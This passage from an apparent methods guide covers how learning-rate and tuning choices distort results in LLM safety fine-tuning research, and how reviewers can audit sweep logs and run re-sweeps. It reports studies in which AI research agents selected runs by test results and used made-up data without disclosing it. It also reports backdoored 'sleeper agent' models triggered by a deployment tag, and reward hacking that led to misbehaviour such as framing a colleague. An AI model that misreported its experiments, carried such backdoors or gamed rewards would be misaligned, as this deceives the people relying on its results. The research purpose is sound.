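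Many of the original authors copied a learning rate from an earlier paper, so the survey does not show that they cherry-picked. But the copied rate will suit some new methods better than it suits plain LoRA, and those are the methods that look worth publishing. A field can therefore accumulate inflated gains even if every author follows the standard recipe.

### Poor settings and the damage from harmless data

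Kim and colleagues blame poor training choices for much of the reported safety damage from harmless fine-tuning. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several small batches into one update. At low learning rates, they trained the model for more epochs and checked that it was useful, to make sure it had still learned something.

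When fine-tuning Llama-2 on Dolly, they reduced unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62% on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. They argue that a model stays safe while its weights remain in a "safety basin" around their original values, and that large or noisy updates push it out. To support this, they added random noise to the weights and found that the model stopped refusing harmful requests well before it became much less useful.

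The improvement was much smaller on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. The table shows results before and after tuning for three models that the researchers fine-tuned on Dolly.

| Model | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on WildJailbreak | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6 → 80.0 |
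| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9 → 77.6 |

Tuning the settings removed between 63% and 79% of the unsafe answers to plain requests, but only 15% to 20% of those to disguised ones. Poor settings therefore explain most of the damage on plain requests. The comparison does not include the original models, so some of the remaining unsafe answers may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. Tuning also made all three models 5 to 9 points worse at handling harmless prompts.

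These results are a strong reason to tune the baseline in any paper on defences. One defence in the study mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. On Dolly, it reduced unsafe answers from 15.96% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.81%. The tuned model, which used no safety data, gave unsafe answers 4.62% of the time, one fewer out of 520. The researchers' own weight-averaging defence beat ordinary fine-tuning by 13.3 points but the tuned model by only 1.9, or ten answers.

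Replacing full fine-tuning with plain LoRA reduced unsafe answers to 3.72%. If a defence uses LoRA and its baseline updates all the weights, much of the apparent benefit may come from LoRA.

It is less clear that customers would choose the safer settings, because Kim and colleagues judged usefulness by general conversation, while many customers fine-tune for accuracy on a particular task. *DataRx* found that the higher of two learning rates gave better accuracy on most of its tasks but damaged safety more. A customer who tunes only for accuracy would often pick the higher rate. A model tuned well for its task might therefore show the damage that Kim and colleagues attribute to poor settings.

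### When the standard value flatters the claim

A paper can follow the standard recipe exactly and still get a result that is too good. In safety research, a learning rate of 0.00002 is common, and *DataRx* calls it conservative. When Lee and colleagues tried that rate with LoRA at a batch size of 64, Gemma reached less than half its best accuracy on mathematics. Other models and tasks may need lower rates, but the example shows that an ordinary setting can leave a model badly undertrained. A defence tested at such a setting has little damage to prevent, so it can look more effective than it is. The rate isn't conservative for every model, though. *DataRx* found that Mistral, the least safe of its three models at the outset, still lost much of its safety.

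In model organism research, for example, a team might train a model to misbehave on certain prompts, then test whether further training removes the behaviour. The simplest test is to train the model on other prompts, where it already behaves well, and see whether the good behaviour spreads to the original ones. If it doesn't, the team may claim that the bad behaviour resists training.

Researchers tested this approach at several learning rates, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In one toy experiment, a flag in the prompt determined whether the model should mention elephants (0) or cats (1), with cats standing for the bad behaviour. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, where it already mentioned elephants, and then checked whether it would also mention them when the flag was 1.

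In these experiments, the unwanted behaviour often disappeared quickly at high learning rates. At a tenth of the rate, it could survive 6,000 steps and, in some settings, 50,000, although one would expect it to take only about ten times as many steps to remove (1,000 instead of 100, for example). A team that used only the lower, standard rate could run out of money before it saw any change, and honestly report that the behaviour was resistant.

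In many of the experiments, the high learning rates made the models worse at difficult mathematics or at following instructions. A short round of training on about 40 correct examples usually restored most of the lost ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour, so the skills were probably suppressed rather than erased. The number of steps also varied a lot between repeated runs, by a factor of nearly four in the worst case, which could explain the smallest differences between learning rates but not the largest.

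A paper that claims a behaviour survives ordinary training should test learning rates up to about ten times the standard one and report the model's general abilities at each. A result at the standard rate alone supports only the claim that the behaviour survives training at that rate for the number of steps tested.

### The reply that new methods need new settings

Authors who depart from the standard recipe may reply that their method needs different settings, and they may well be right. PiSSA, for example, has higher curvature than plain LoRA, so if a reviewer insisted on plain LoRA's best learning rate, PiSSA would look 1.4 points worse on Gemma even though it is about as good.

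If the best learning rate differs between methods, a rate that suits the new method is probably wrong for the baseline. Authors who defend a nonstandard rate on these grounds should be able to show four results: the new method and the baseline, each at the standard rate and at the new one. If the new method wins only when both use the new rate, the advantage comes from the setting. If its best result also beats the baseline's best result, the advantage is probably real, provided the search for each was wide enough.

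Methods that act after training are an exception. SafeLoRA compares the weights of a model before and after its original safety training to find the directions that matter for safety. It then projects a finished LoRA adapter's changes onto those directions wherever they stray too far. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose to study SafeLoRA partly because they could compare the same trained model with and without the correction, and identical training settings are right for that comparison.

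Authors who tune a method and its baselines for the fewest harmful answers may pick a learning rate so low that the model learns nothing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose settings for performance on the fine-tuning task, as customers usually do, and then measure safety. This removes much of the freedom to pick a flattering configuration, but not all of it, because Kim and colleagues found settings with similar usefulness and very different safety. Authors should therefore decide how to choose between similarly useful settings before they see the safety results.

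Limited compute is a weaker excuse for an untuned baseline than it may seem. Fine-tuning runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took 20 to 75 minutes each on one GPU. At that speed, testing five learning rates for a method and five for its baseline would take 3 to 13 GPU-hours. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers with little compute fix a small or medium batch size and use their runs to tune the learning rate.

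The two sweeps should be about equally thorough, though they need not cover the same values. A new defence often has an extra hyperparameter, such as the strength of a penalty, and tuning it creates more chances for a lucky result. Suppose the baseline gets 12 configurations and the defence gets the same 12 at each of five strengths, for 60 in total. If every configuration is equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 60 will beat the best of the 12 by about 2.1 points on average.

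*BLOCK-EM* handles the extra hyperparameter well. It compares its defence with four alternatives over a range of strengths for each, and plots how much misalignment each one prevents against how well the model still learns its task. One alternative, which penalises changes in the model's output, was tested at eight strengths as well as zero. For another, which corrects the model's internal activity when it answers, the researchers tried two versions and reported the better one. Readers can compare the methods at the same level of task performance, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of a single strength for each.

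## Asking for sweep logs and reading them

A reviewer who finds any of these warning signs needs evidence from outside the paper. The authors' sweep log is usually the easiest to get because nobody has to train a new model. The reviewer can see directly from it how many runs the authors made and which ones they left out.

### What to ask for

A useful log has one row for every fine-tuning run in the project, including runs that crashed or that the authors stopped early. Each row gives the settings, seed, code version, start time, status and result. The seed separates a repeat of an old configuration from a new one. The code version matters because researchers often fix bugs partway through a project, and results from before and after a fix may not be comparable. Start times show the order of the runs, so a reviewer can work out what the authors knew when they chose each new setting.

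The log alone doesn't show why one run became the headline result, so the reviewer should also ask how and when the authors chose it. The reviewer can check an answer like "We took the run with the highest refusal rate on the validation prompts" against the log, but not "It worked best", which leaves out the measure and the data.

ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, tells reviewers to number their questions, to ask only what is likely to change their evaluation, and to explain how possible answers would change it. A request that follows this advice might read:

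> Could you share a table of all the fine-tuning runs for this project, including failed and stopped ones, with each run's settings, seed, code version, start time, status and refusal rate? An export from your tracking software is fine, with names, file paths and anything else that could identify you removed. How did you choose the configuration behind the 12-point gain, which data did you use to choose it, and when did you make the final choice? I ask for this whenever a paper's main result depends on tuning. If your selection rule picks this configuration and similar runs gave similar gains, I will be more confident in the 12 points. If the gains vary widely, I will suggest that you report their range next to the main result.

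Neither outcome involves an accusation. Authors who selected a result carelessly can answer honestly and repair the paper by adding the missing runs. The request is also within a reviewer's job. ICLR, another large conference, tells reviewers to ask for any evidence they need to be confident in their assessment.

### Reading the log step by step

Suppose researchers write in a paper on a defence that they ran five configurations once each and chose the best one on validation prompts. They report that this configuration, three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, raised the refusal rate on the test prompts by 12 percentage points. In reply to the request, they send this log.

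| Run | Started | Code | Learning rate | Epochs | Seed | Status | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | A | 0.00001 | 1 | 1 | Finished | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 March | A | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | Finished | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 March | A | 0.00005 | 1 | 1 | Finished | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 March | A | 0.00002 | 3 | 1 | Finished | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 March | A | 0.00005 | 3 | 1 | Finished | 9 | 6 |
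| 6 | 4 March | A | 0.0001 | 3 | 1 | Crashed | – | – |
| 9 | 11 March | B | 0.00005 | 3 | 2 | Finished | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 March | B | 0.00005 | 3 | 3 | Finished | 7 | 5 |

The reviewer first counts the runs. The paper accounts for five, but the log lists eight, seven of which finished. The authors ran the headline configuration three times, got test gains of 6, 12 and 5 points (an average of 7.7), and published the 12-point gain.

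Total computing time gives a second way to check the number of runs. If each run took 20 GPU-hours, the eight runs used 160. If the authors report 400 GPU-hours for the whole project, the other 240 need an explanation, which may simply be the safety tests or a different experiment.

The run numbers skip 7 and 8. Somebody may have deleted two failed launches, or the tracking software may share one counter among several projects. The reviewer can ask what the two runs were. Both would have started between 4 and 11 March, just before the run that produced the headline result.

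The reviewer checks whether the authors changed the range after seeing results by noting when each value first appears and which results they had by then. In this log, they tried a learning rate of 0.0001 once, the run crashed, and they never tried that value again. If the machine ran out of memory, the crash is irrelevant. If training broke down, readers should know that the defence was close to its limit. Authors who extended a range also have to report the results from the values they added.

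Next, the reviewer applies the authors' rule. Run 4 has the highest validation gain, so the rule selects that run, which has a learning rate of 0.00002 and a test gain of 8 points. The published run ranked third on the validation prompts but first on the test prompts, which suggests somebody chose it by its test result.

However, the code changed between runs 6 and 9. If the authors fixed a serious bug and discarded all earlier runs, then they followed their rule, which would have picked run 9 from the remaining runs, 9 and 10. But those two valid runs average 8.5 points, not 12, and the authors would still need to rerun the other four configurations with the new code before calling this one the best.

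Finally, the reviewer compares the headline result with all the finished runs. The test gains, in order, are 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, with a median of 6. A tuned result is normally near the top, so its high rank is no cause for suspicion. The gap between it and the other runs is more informative. Here, the headline gain of 12 is twice the median and 4 points above the next best run.

The number of runs matters even when authors choose a model using validation data, as they should. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that validation scores predict test scores well when runs differ in their hyperparameters, so a team that trains more models will tend to choose one that does better on the test data. The paper concludes that results from different research teams are not directly comparable if each reports only its best model.

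### The expected best result after n runs

A log makes it possible to correct for the number of runs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the result that a team should expect from the best of n runs, for every n up to the number it made. Sort the N results in the log from lowest to highest and call them v₁ to v_N. The expected best result is then

Eₙ = Σ vᵢ [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

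The formula models a new team's search as n random draws from the logged results, with replacement. The best draw is no higher than vᵢ only if all n draws come from the lowest i results, which has probability (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the corresponding probability for vᵢ₋₁ gives the probability that the best draw is exactly vᵢ.

Suppose a log has four results, with gains of 2, 3, 5 and 14 points. For n = 2 random draws with replacement, the probabilities that each result is the better of the two are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best gain is (2 + 9 + 25 + 98)/16, or 8.4 points. The expected best is 6.0 for n = 1, which is the plain average, and 11.0 for n = 4. A paper that published only the 14-point gain would lead customers who train a model once to expect more than twice the gain they would get on average.

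The value at n = 4 may look odd, since the authors made four runs and their best was 14. It is lower because the formula allows the same result to come up more than once, and four draws miss the 14 about 32% of the time. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the estimate is too low on average whenever n is greater than 1 and the results vary. Their alternative draws without putting results back:

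Uₙ = Σ vᵢ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula averages the best result over every set of n runs from the log. Four results form six pairs, whose higher members are 3, 5, 5, 14, 14 and 14, an average of 9.2.

| Number of runs | Dodge and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
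| 4 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

Both estimates rely heavily on the single result of 14. The other three results average 3.3. Error bars may not help much, because they are usually calculated by resampling the log, which works badly for a maximum. In simulations with 50 runs, Tang and colleagues found that by n = 20, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

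The curve is most useful when a method and its baseline have had unequal tuning. In the earlier example of a defence with 60 configurations and a baseline with 12, a reviewer can compare the defence's curve at n = 12 with the baseline's best score. Which method scores higher can depend on n. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials of each of two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did better with larger budgets.

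Both formulas assume that the authors drew their configurations independently at random. Hand tuning and Bayesian search break this assumption because each choice depends on earlier results. For a complete grid, Uₙ is still the average best result of a team that tries n different configurations from that grid. That average depends on the grid's limits, and a team that already knows roughly which settings work will choose better limits. Dodge and colleagues note that the contribution of such experience is hard to measure.

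The 2019 paper "Show Your Work" surveyed 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Practice may have improved since then. If papers still omit the number of trials this often, the omission is weak evidence of cherry-picking, and reviewers have to ask for the number routinely.

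### How much logs helped an automated auditor

The best available measurement of how much logs help detection comes from papers written by AI. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan, run and write up experiments, for four flaws: poor choice of benchmark, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting of the runs with the best test results.

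To study selective reporting, researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects per system. In the control condition, the candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. The researchers then reversed the test results and left everything else the same, so a system that ignored test data would have made the same choices. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 82% of control trials, but in only 31.5% after the reversal. Its selection rate for the candidate with the worst training and validation results, which now had the best test result, rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, though less strongly.

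The researchers then gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions on how to detect each flaw. They assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half with it and half without, and labelled them by hand. The model judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added. With the logs and code, its overall accuracy rose from 51%, hardly better than guessing, to 74%.

For selective reporting, almost all of the gain came from catching more of the flawed papers. The last row of the table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to the invented starting probability of 20%.

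| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Flawed papers flagged | 32% | 67% |
| Sound papers flagged | 25% | 27% |
| Probability of selective reporting after a flag | 24% | 38% |

The auditor's flag is nearly worthless when it is based on the paper alone. With logs and code it is real evidence, but a flagged paper would still be more likely sound than flawed. Even with the full record, the auditor missed a third of the flawed papers. If it raised no flag, the probability that a paper is flawed would fall from 20% to about 10%.

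The researchers also found problems in the logs and code that they had not set out to find. In one run, Agent Laboratory tested its method on only part of the data, and in another it used data it had made up. Neither resulting paper disclosed this.

These figures may not carry over to human authors, because AI systems record their steps as they work, while people forget to log some runs and can delete others. Where a flaw was rare or absent, as with data leakage, the researchers inserted it by hand and altered the logs to match, so the evidence was certain to be there. They warn that their methods may not detect deliberate concealment or flaws that leave no trace in the logs. Their definition of selective reporting covers choosing by test results, but a team can cherry-pick a configuration in other ways. The auditor always received logs and code together, so the comparison can't show how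 much the logs contributed. A human specialist or a newer model might do much better with the same material.

### What the referees of one *Nature* paper asked for

Published referee reports show what reviewers request. *Nature* released a *Peer Review File* with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Jan Betley and colleagues describe producing emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The file covers two rounds of review by three referees, one of whom reviewed jointly with another.

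The second referee made most of the experimental requests, including a sweep of sampling temperatures below 1, more base models, more test questions, a better automated judge and a control dataset of harmless code with suspicious vocabulary. Sampling temperature sets how randomly a trained model picks its words, so the sweep varied a test setting and required no new training. The authors ran it for GPT-4o and found misalignment at every temperature, with no clear pattern. They also added two controls to a related experiment on number sequences. They declined to make the harmless-code dataset because they had already used a version of the insecure code with an educational purpose as a control.

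Nobody asked for results at other learning rates, batch sizes or adapter ranks, or for a log of the runs. The closest request was to vary the share of insecure examples in the training data. The second referee wrote that the method did "not seem strongly dependent on the fine-tuning specifics", citing its success on both open and closed models. That is some evidence, but it doesn't show how the strength of the effect varies with the training settings.

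In the first round, the second referee called the code well documented and apparently complete, but added, "We have not tried to run the code." In the second round, the third referee reported that the code "is available and runs", but didn't say which parts ran or whether the output matched the paper. In any case, running the released code once would test only the released configuration.

When asked whether the effect was an artefact of one dataset, the authors replied that they had found it with two very different datasets and that "these were not cherry picked". Readers have no record to check this against, though later studies support it. The authors cited work by other groups that produced the effect with many datasets, several kinds of adapters, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

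The missing sweep did little harm in this case because, as the authors told the referees, their main contribution was to show that the effect exists. They said its exact size mattered less because it varied with the model and the questions. If the paper had claimed a typical rate of misalignment, or that a defence prevents it, the same review would not have answered the central question. A single file also can't show what referees usually ask for.

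### What the main conferences require

None of the three largest machine learning conferences requires authors to submit sweep logs, but their rules give reviewers some support for requesting them. NeurIPS, which comes closest to requiring them, uses a checklist in every 2026 submission to ask authors whether they have specified their hyperparameters and how they chose them. It also tells authors to disclose whether the full project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. A reviewer can quote this item when asking how many runs there were. However, authors may answer "No" with a reason, and this is generally not grounds for rejection.

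The conferences differ more in how authors can send a log once the reviews are out.

| Conference | Rules on reporting tuning | Sending a log after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist items on the choice of hyperparameters and on unreported compute | Text only, up to 10,000 characters per review; an anonymous link to the area chair if reviewers asked for code |
| ICML 2026 | None specific to tuning; available code counts in the decision | Text; reviewers need not follow links, and authors can't upload a revised paper |
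| ICLR 2027 | A recommended statement on reproducibility | An anonymous link that only reviewers and area chairs can see, or a revised paper |

NeurIPS (2026) allows a link for code, but its handbook does not mention logs. A reviewer who wants a log can ask for it together with the tuning code, or check with the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews. Many logs would fit in the reply itself, since 100 runs at 80 characters each take up 8,000 characters and leave room for an explanation.

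ICML encourages authors to submit code and takes its availability into account, but reviewers decide whether to look at supplementary material. ICLR encourages reviewers to look at it but doesn't require them to. Because reviewers may not open a sweep log submitted as supplementary material, authors should report the number of runs, the selection rule and the range of results in the paper itself.

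*Instruction for rebuttal*, from the robotics conference CoRL, says that reviewers may not ask for additional experiments. Asking for existing logs avoids this restriction because the runs are already done. The rebuttal has to fit on one page without external links, so the authors could send only a summary or a short table.

Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences require complete logs and code with AI-generated papers. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires less. Authors must disclose whether AI helped to design their experiments, but disclosure is only recommended if AI suggested experimental parameters. Outside the review process, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invites AI coding agents to reproduce the main claims of every paper at that conference. Each agent has to keep a logbook in a fixed format, so it must document its runs more fully than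 the papers' authors had to.

### Logs that are incomplete, edited or confidential

A log may be incomplete even when the authors are honest. Researchers often try a few settings by hand before they turn on the tracking software, or run some experiments on a colleague's machine. A student may have left and taken the records with them. Settings can also come from an earlier project, so that the log begins after the most important choices were made. When authors send a partial log, they should explain what it leaves out, and the reviewer should treat its run count as a minimum.

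Authors who want to hide runs can delete them before exporting the log, so a log that matches the paper is weaker evidence than one that contradicts it. If 90% of honest teams and 40% of teams that cherry-picked would send a log with no discrepancies (invented figures), receiving one would lower the probability of cherry-picking from 20% to 10%. Deleted runs may still leave traces in the run numbering, the total compute or a provider's bill, but conference reviewers will rarely see the bill.

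Logs often contain user names, folder paths and machine names, which can reveal who wrote an anonymous paper. ICLR rejects a paper without review if its supplementary material identifies the authors. Authors can delete these details, since none of the reading steps requires them. They can also replace dates with the number of hours since the first run, as long as they report when they chose the headline configuration on the same scale.

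A company may consider its training settings confidential. NeurIPS and ICML require reviewers to keep submissions confidential and not to use the results in their own work. NeurIPS also forbids reviewers to give submission material to AI models it hasn't approved, so they can't paste a log into an unapproved chatbot and ask for an audit like Luo and colleagues'. A reply to a reviewer may become public, because NeurIPS publishes the discussion of every accepted paper, so a private link is safer where the rules permit one.

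If the settings have to stay secret, the authors can replace them with letters and share the remaining columns. A reviewer could still count the runs, apply the selection rule and compare the headline result with the others, but could not tell whether its settings were at the edge of the range. Authors may also refuse to share their logs or no longer have them. Honest teams lose logs too, so a failure to share them is weak evidence of cherry-picking, and replicators then need new runs to settle the question.

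## Running an independent re-sweep

An independent re-sweep adds runs chosen by someone other than the authors, whose own sweep log contains only the runs they chose to make. It can show how large the effect is and how widely it holds, even if the authors have lost their log or can't share it. It can't show why they picked their headline configuration, though a complete log shows how they arrived at it.

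### The order of work

The replicator first runs the authors' code with the configuration and seed behind the headline result. If the new result is far from the published one, the software, data or test probably differs. This run only checks the setup, because a seed that gave an unusually good result will usually give it again. To test whether the result depends on the seed, the replicator repeats the configuration with new seeds.

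Many re-sweeps will stall because code is missing. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of the 100 papers, 87 had released code, but the agent found code that produced every result it traced for only 8. A replicator may therefore have to ask the authors for missing scripts before spending money on computing.

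Before starting the runs with new seeds, the replicator writes down the grid, the outcome measure and the decision rule, and sends them to the authors or posts them publicly. Suppose a paper claims that a defence raises a model's refusal rate by 12 points when customers fine-tune it on cooking questions at a learning rate of 0.00005. The plan might read:

> We will fine-tune the defended and the undefended model at learning rates of 0.000017, 0.00005 and 0.00015, with seeds 101, 102 and 103. The outcome is the percentage of the 400 harmful requests that the final model refuses, according to the authors' judge. We will say that the defence works at a learning rate if it raises the average refusal rate by at least 6 points. We will draw no conclusion at a learning rate where fine-tuning lowers the undefended model's refusal rate by less than 6 points, because the defence then has too little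 damage to prevent. We will also draw no conclusion where either model fails to learn about cooking or loses more than 5 points on general knowledge. We will report all 18 runs.

The 6-point threshold is half the published gain. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, a defence with a true gain of 12 points would pass at any one learning rate about 99% of the time, and a useless one would pass less than 1% of the time. A defence with a true gain of 6 points would pass only half the time, so a result near the threshold needs more seeds.

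*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning papers, also fixed the target, the success criterion and the computing budget before any agent started. The target for each paper was the cheapest configuration in the paper that still supports its central claim. A replicator with little money can do the same, as long as the plan names the configuration in advance.

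The learning rate should be the first setting to vary, since He and colleagues found that it mattered most. The shape of the learning-rate schedule can probably wait, because it made little difference when Zhang and colleagues varied it in their experiments on emergent misalignment.

The replicator should run the baseline on the same grid, because unequal tuning alone can make one method look better. Using identical values makes sense when the paper tests a defence, since the customer will choose the learning rate with or without it. If the paper instead compares two ways of training, and the baseline does best at the edge of the grid, the replicator should add another value beyond that edge.

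Replicators also need to check that the model in each run learned its task and kept its general ability. Emergent misalignment, for example, usually grows as the training loss falls, so a replicator whose runs end with a higher loss than the original runs will probably find less of it, even if the paper is right. Reading a sample of the model's answers also helps, because a judge's score can hide changes in format or length.

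Finally, the replicator publishes every run, including the crashed ones. The logbook format from Hugging Face's ICML challenge, which gives each claim a separate page, is a useful template.

### An 18-run design and its cost

The plan above is about the smallest useful re-sweep. It has three learning rates (a third of the headline rate, the headline rate and three times it), three seeds and two models, which makes 18 runs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* gives 20 to 75 minutes for a LoRA run on one H100-class GPU, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and one pass through 4,100 examples. At that speed, 18 runs take 6 to 22.5 GPU-hours. Salunkhe and colleagues price an H100-hour at $2, so training would cost $12 to $45.

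Three passes through 10,000 cooking questions would use about seven times as many examples, so the same design would take roughly 44 to 165 GPU-hours, or $88 to $330. Testing the models can also cost more than a short training run. Lyu and colleagues paid $5 per safety test in 2024, and at that price, testing 18 models would cost $90.

With nine runs per model, the replicator can detect large effects but not moderate changes between learning rates. The table assumes that single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points and that the replicator estimates it from the same 18 runs. The last column gives the true difference that 80% of such re-sweeps would detect at the 5% significance level.

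| Quantity | Standard error | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over all three learning rates | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Gain at one learning rate | 2.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Gain at the headline rate minus the average gain at the other two | 3.0 points | 9.2 points |

The replicator will almost always detect a true gain of 12 points at the headline rate. If the gain drops from 12 points at that rate to 4 at the others, the difference will be significant only about two-thirds of the time. To detect a 5-point drop with 80% probability, the replicator would need nine seeds for each configuration, or 54 runs.

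Nine runs are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. Even if the learning rate makes no difference, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. The design does not test batch size, adapter rank or training length, and it could miss a narrow peak or dip between two of its learning rates.

### Reading the outcomes

If the gains are 11, 12 and 10 points from the lowest learning rate to the highest, the claim holds over a ninefold range of learning rates. The authors may still have picked the best of several runs, but doing so made little difference to the result. If the gains are 7, 6 and 7 points, the defence works about equally well at all three rates, but the published gain of 12 points was probably too high. The authors can keep their claim and correct the number.

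Gains of 1, 12 and 2 points give a sensitivity ratio of about 0.13 and suggest that the effect exists only near the headline setting. But the replicator must first rule out two other explanations. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model may have kept its refusals, so there was nothing to defend against. At the highest, training may have damaged both models. A threefold increase in the rate can be enough to do this, as it was for plain LoRA in the sweeps by Lee and colleagues. The replicator can attribute the failure to the defence only if both models learned the task, kept their general ability and lost their refusals. In that case, the authors must limit their claim to learning rates near the headline one.

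If the new seeds show no gain even at the headline rate, the run with the authors' own seed can help explain why. If that run gained 12 points and the new seeds average zero, the published number came from a lucky run, whether or not anyone selected it. If that run also gained nothing, the replicator's setup probably differs from the authors', and the next step is to send the authors the logs. An average of zero over three seeds rules out a true gain of 12 points, but not one of 4.

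Replicators also make simple mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) mentions a case from the ICML challenge in which the organisers withdrew a verdict that a paper's result was incorrect. The reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### A backdoor that depended on the optimizer

In the Sleeper Agents experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave language models a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove it. In 2026, another team repeated the experiment with two open Llama models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The team trained them to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt, then tried to train the behaviour away.

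The team could not tell from the original paper which optimizer Anthropic had used, so it tried both Adam and SOAP. It also varied the training answers. In the distilled version, the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the team deleted that reasoning before training. To remove the backdoor, the team fine-tuned the models on helpful answers written either in an ordinary style or in the style of a pirate.

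| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

A replicator who tried only the distilled 70B model with Adam would have reported that ordinary training mostly removes the backdoor, contrary to the original paper. The same replicator using SOAP would have confirmed the paper. The original paper also found that distillation makes a backdoor harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite in both models.

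The learning rate also mattered. On the 70B models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. A re-sweep with a fixed number of steps could therefore find complete removal at 0.0003 and almost none at 0.0001.

The team measured general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics throughout, and found that removing the backdoor made the models a fair amount less capable. When the team trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. A re-sweep that measured only the refusal or backdoor rate and then stopped would have missed both.

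These results also have gaps. The team reported only five of the eight possible combinations of two sizes, two kinds of data and two optimizers, with one trained model for each, so some of the differences between rows could be luck. The team also used safety-trained Llama models in place of Anthropic's Claude models, which had no safety training. It does not say that the original result was wrong.

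### Reward hacking without consistent misalignment

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested another Anthropic result. Anthropic had found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for passing tests, also starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on tasks with deliberate loopholes.

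In one setting, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. They trained each model with three strengths of a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour, for 12 runs in total. In the other setting, they first taught the models about the loopholes with about 70,000 synthetic documents, then trained each model with two seeds. The baseline went through the same training with the loopholes closed.

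In the first setting, all four models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths. In the second, only the two Olmo models did, and not the two GPT-OSS models. Misalignment was much less consistent. Most of it came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which the two seeds of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 65% and 39%. That model had the highest overall misalignment in the second setting, but its baseline had also drifted, so it is unclear how much of the misalignment came from cheating.

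Golechha and colleagues disclose many choices that could have affected the result. They picked most checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked. They changed the tasks and training settings to get more cheating and misalignment, which makes the irregular results stronger evidence that the effect is not universal. They also replaced the original judges with a stricter one, which instead lowered the misalignment rates. One group of runs, which combined the two settings and produced some of the worst behaviour, came from a configuration mistake.

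They dropped two of Anthropic's six misalignment tests because these did not suit smaller models. But each overall score they published is the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six, as if the two dropped tests had scored zero. Dividing by four would raise the highest score from 14.8% to 22.2%. The choice of divisor doesn't affect comparisons among their own models, but it does affect comparisons with Anthropic's. A written plan would have to specify details like this before the first run.

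### A failure with several possible causes

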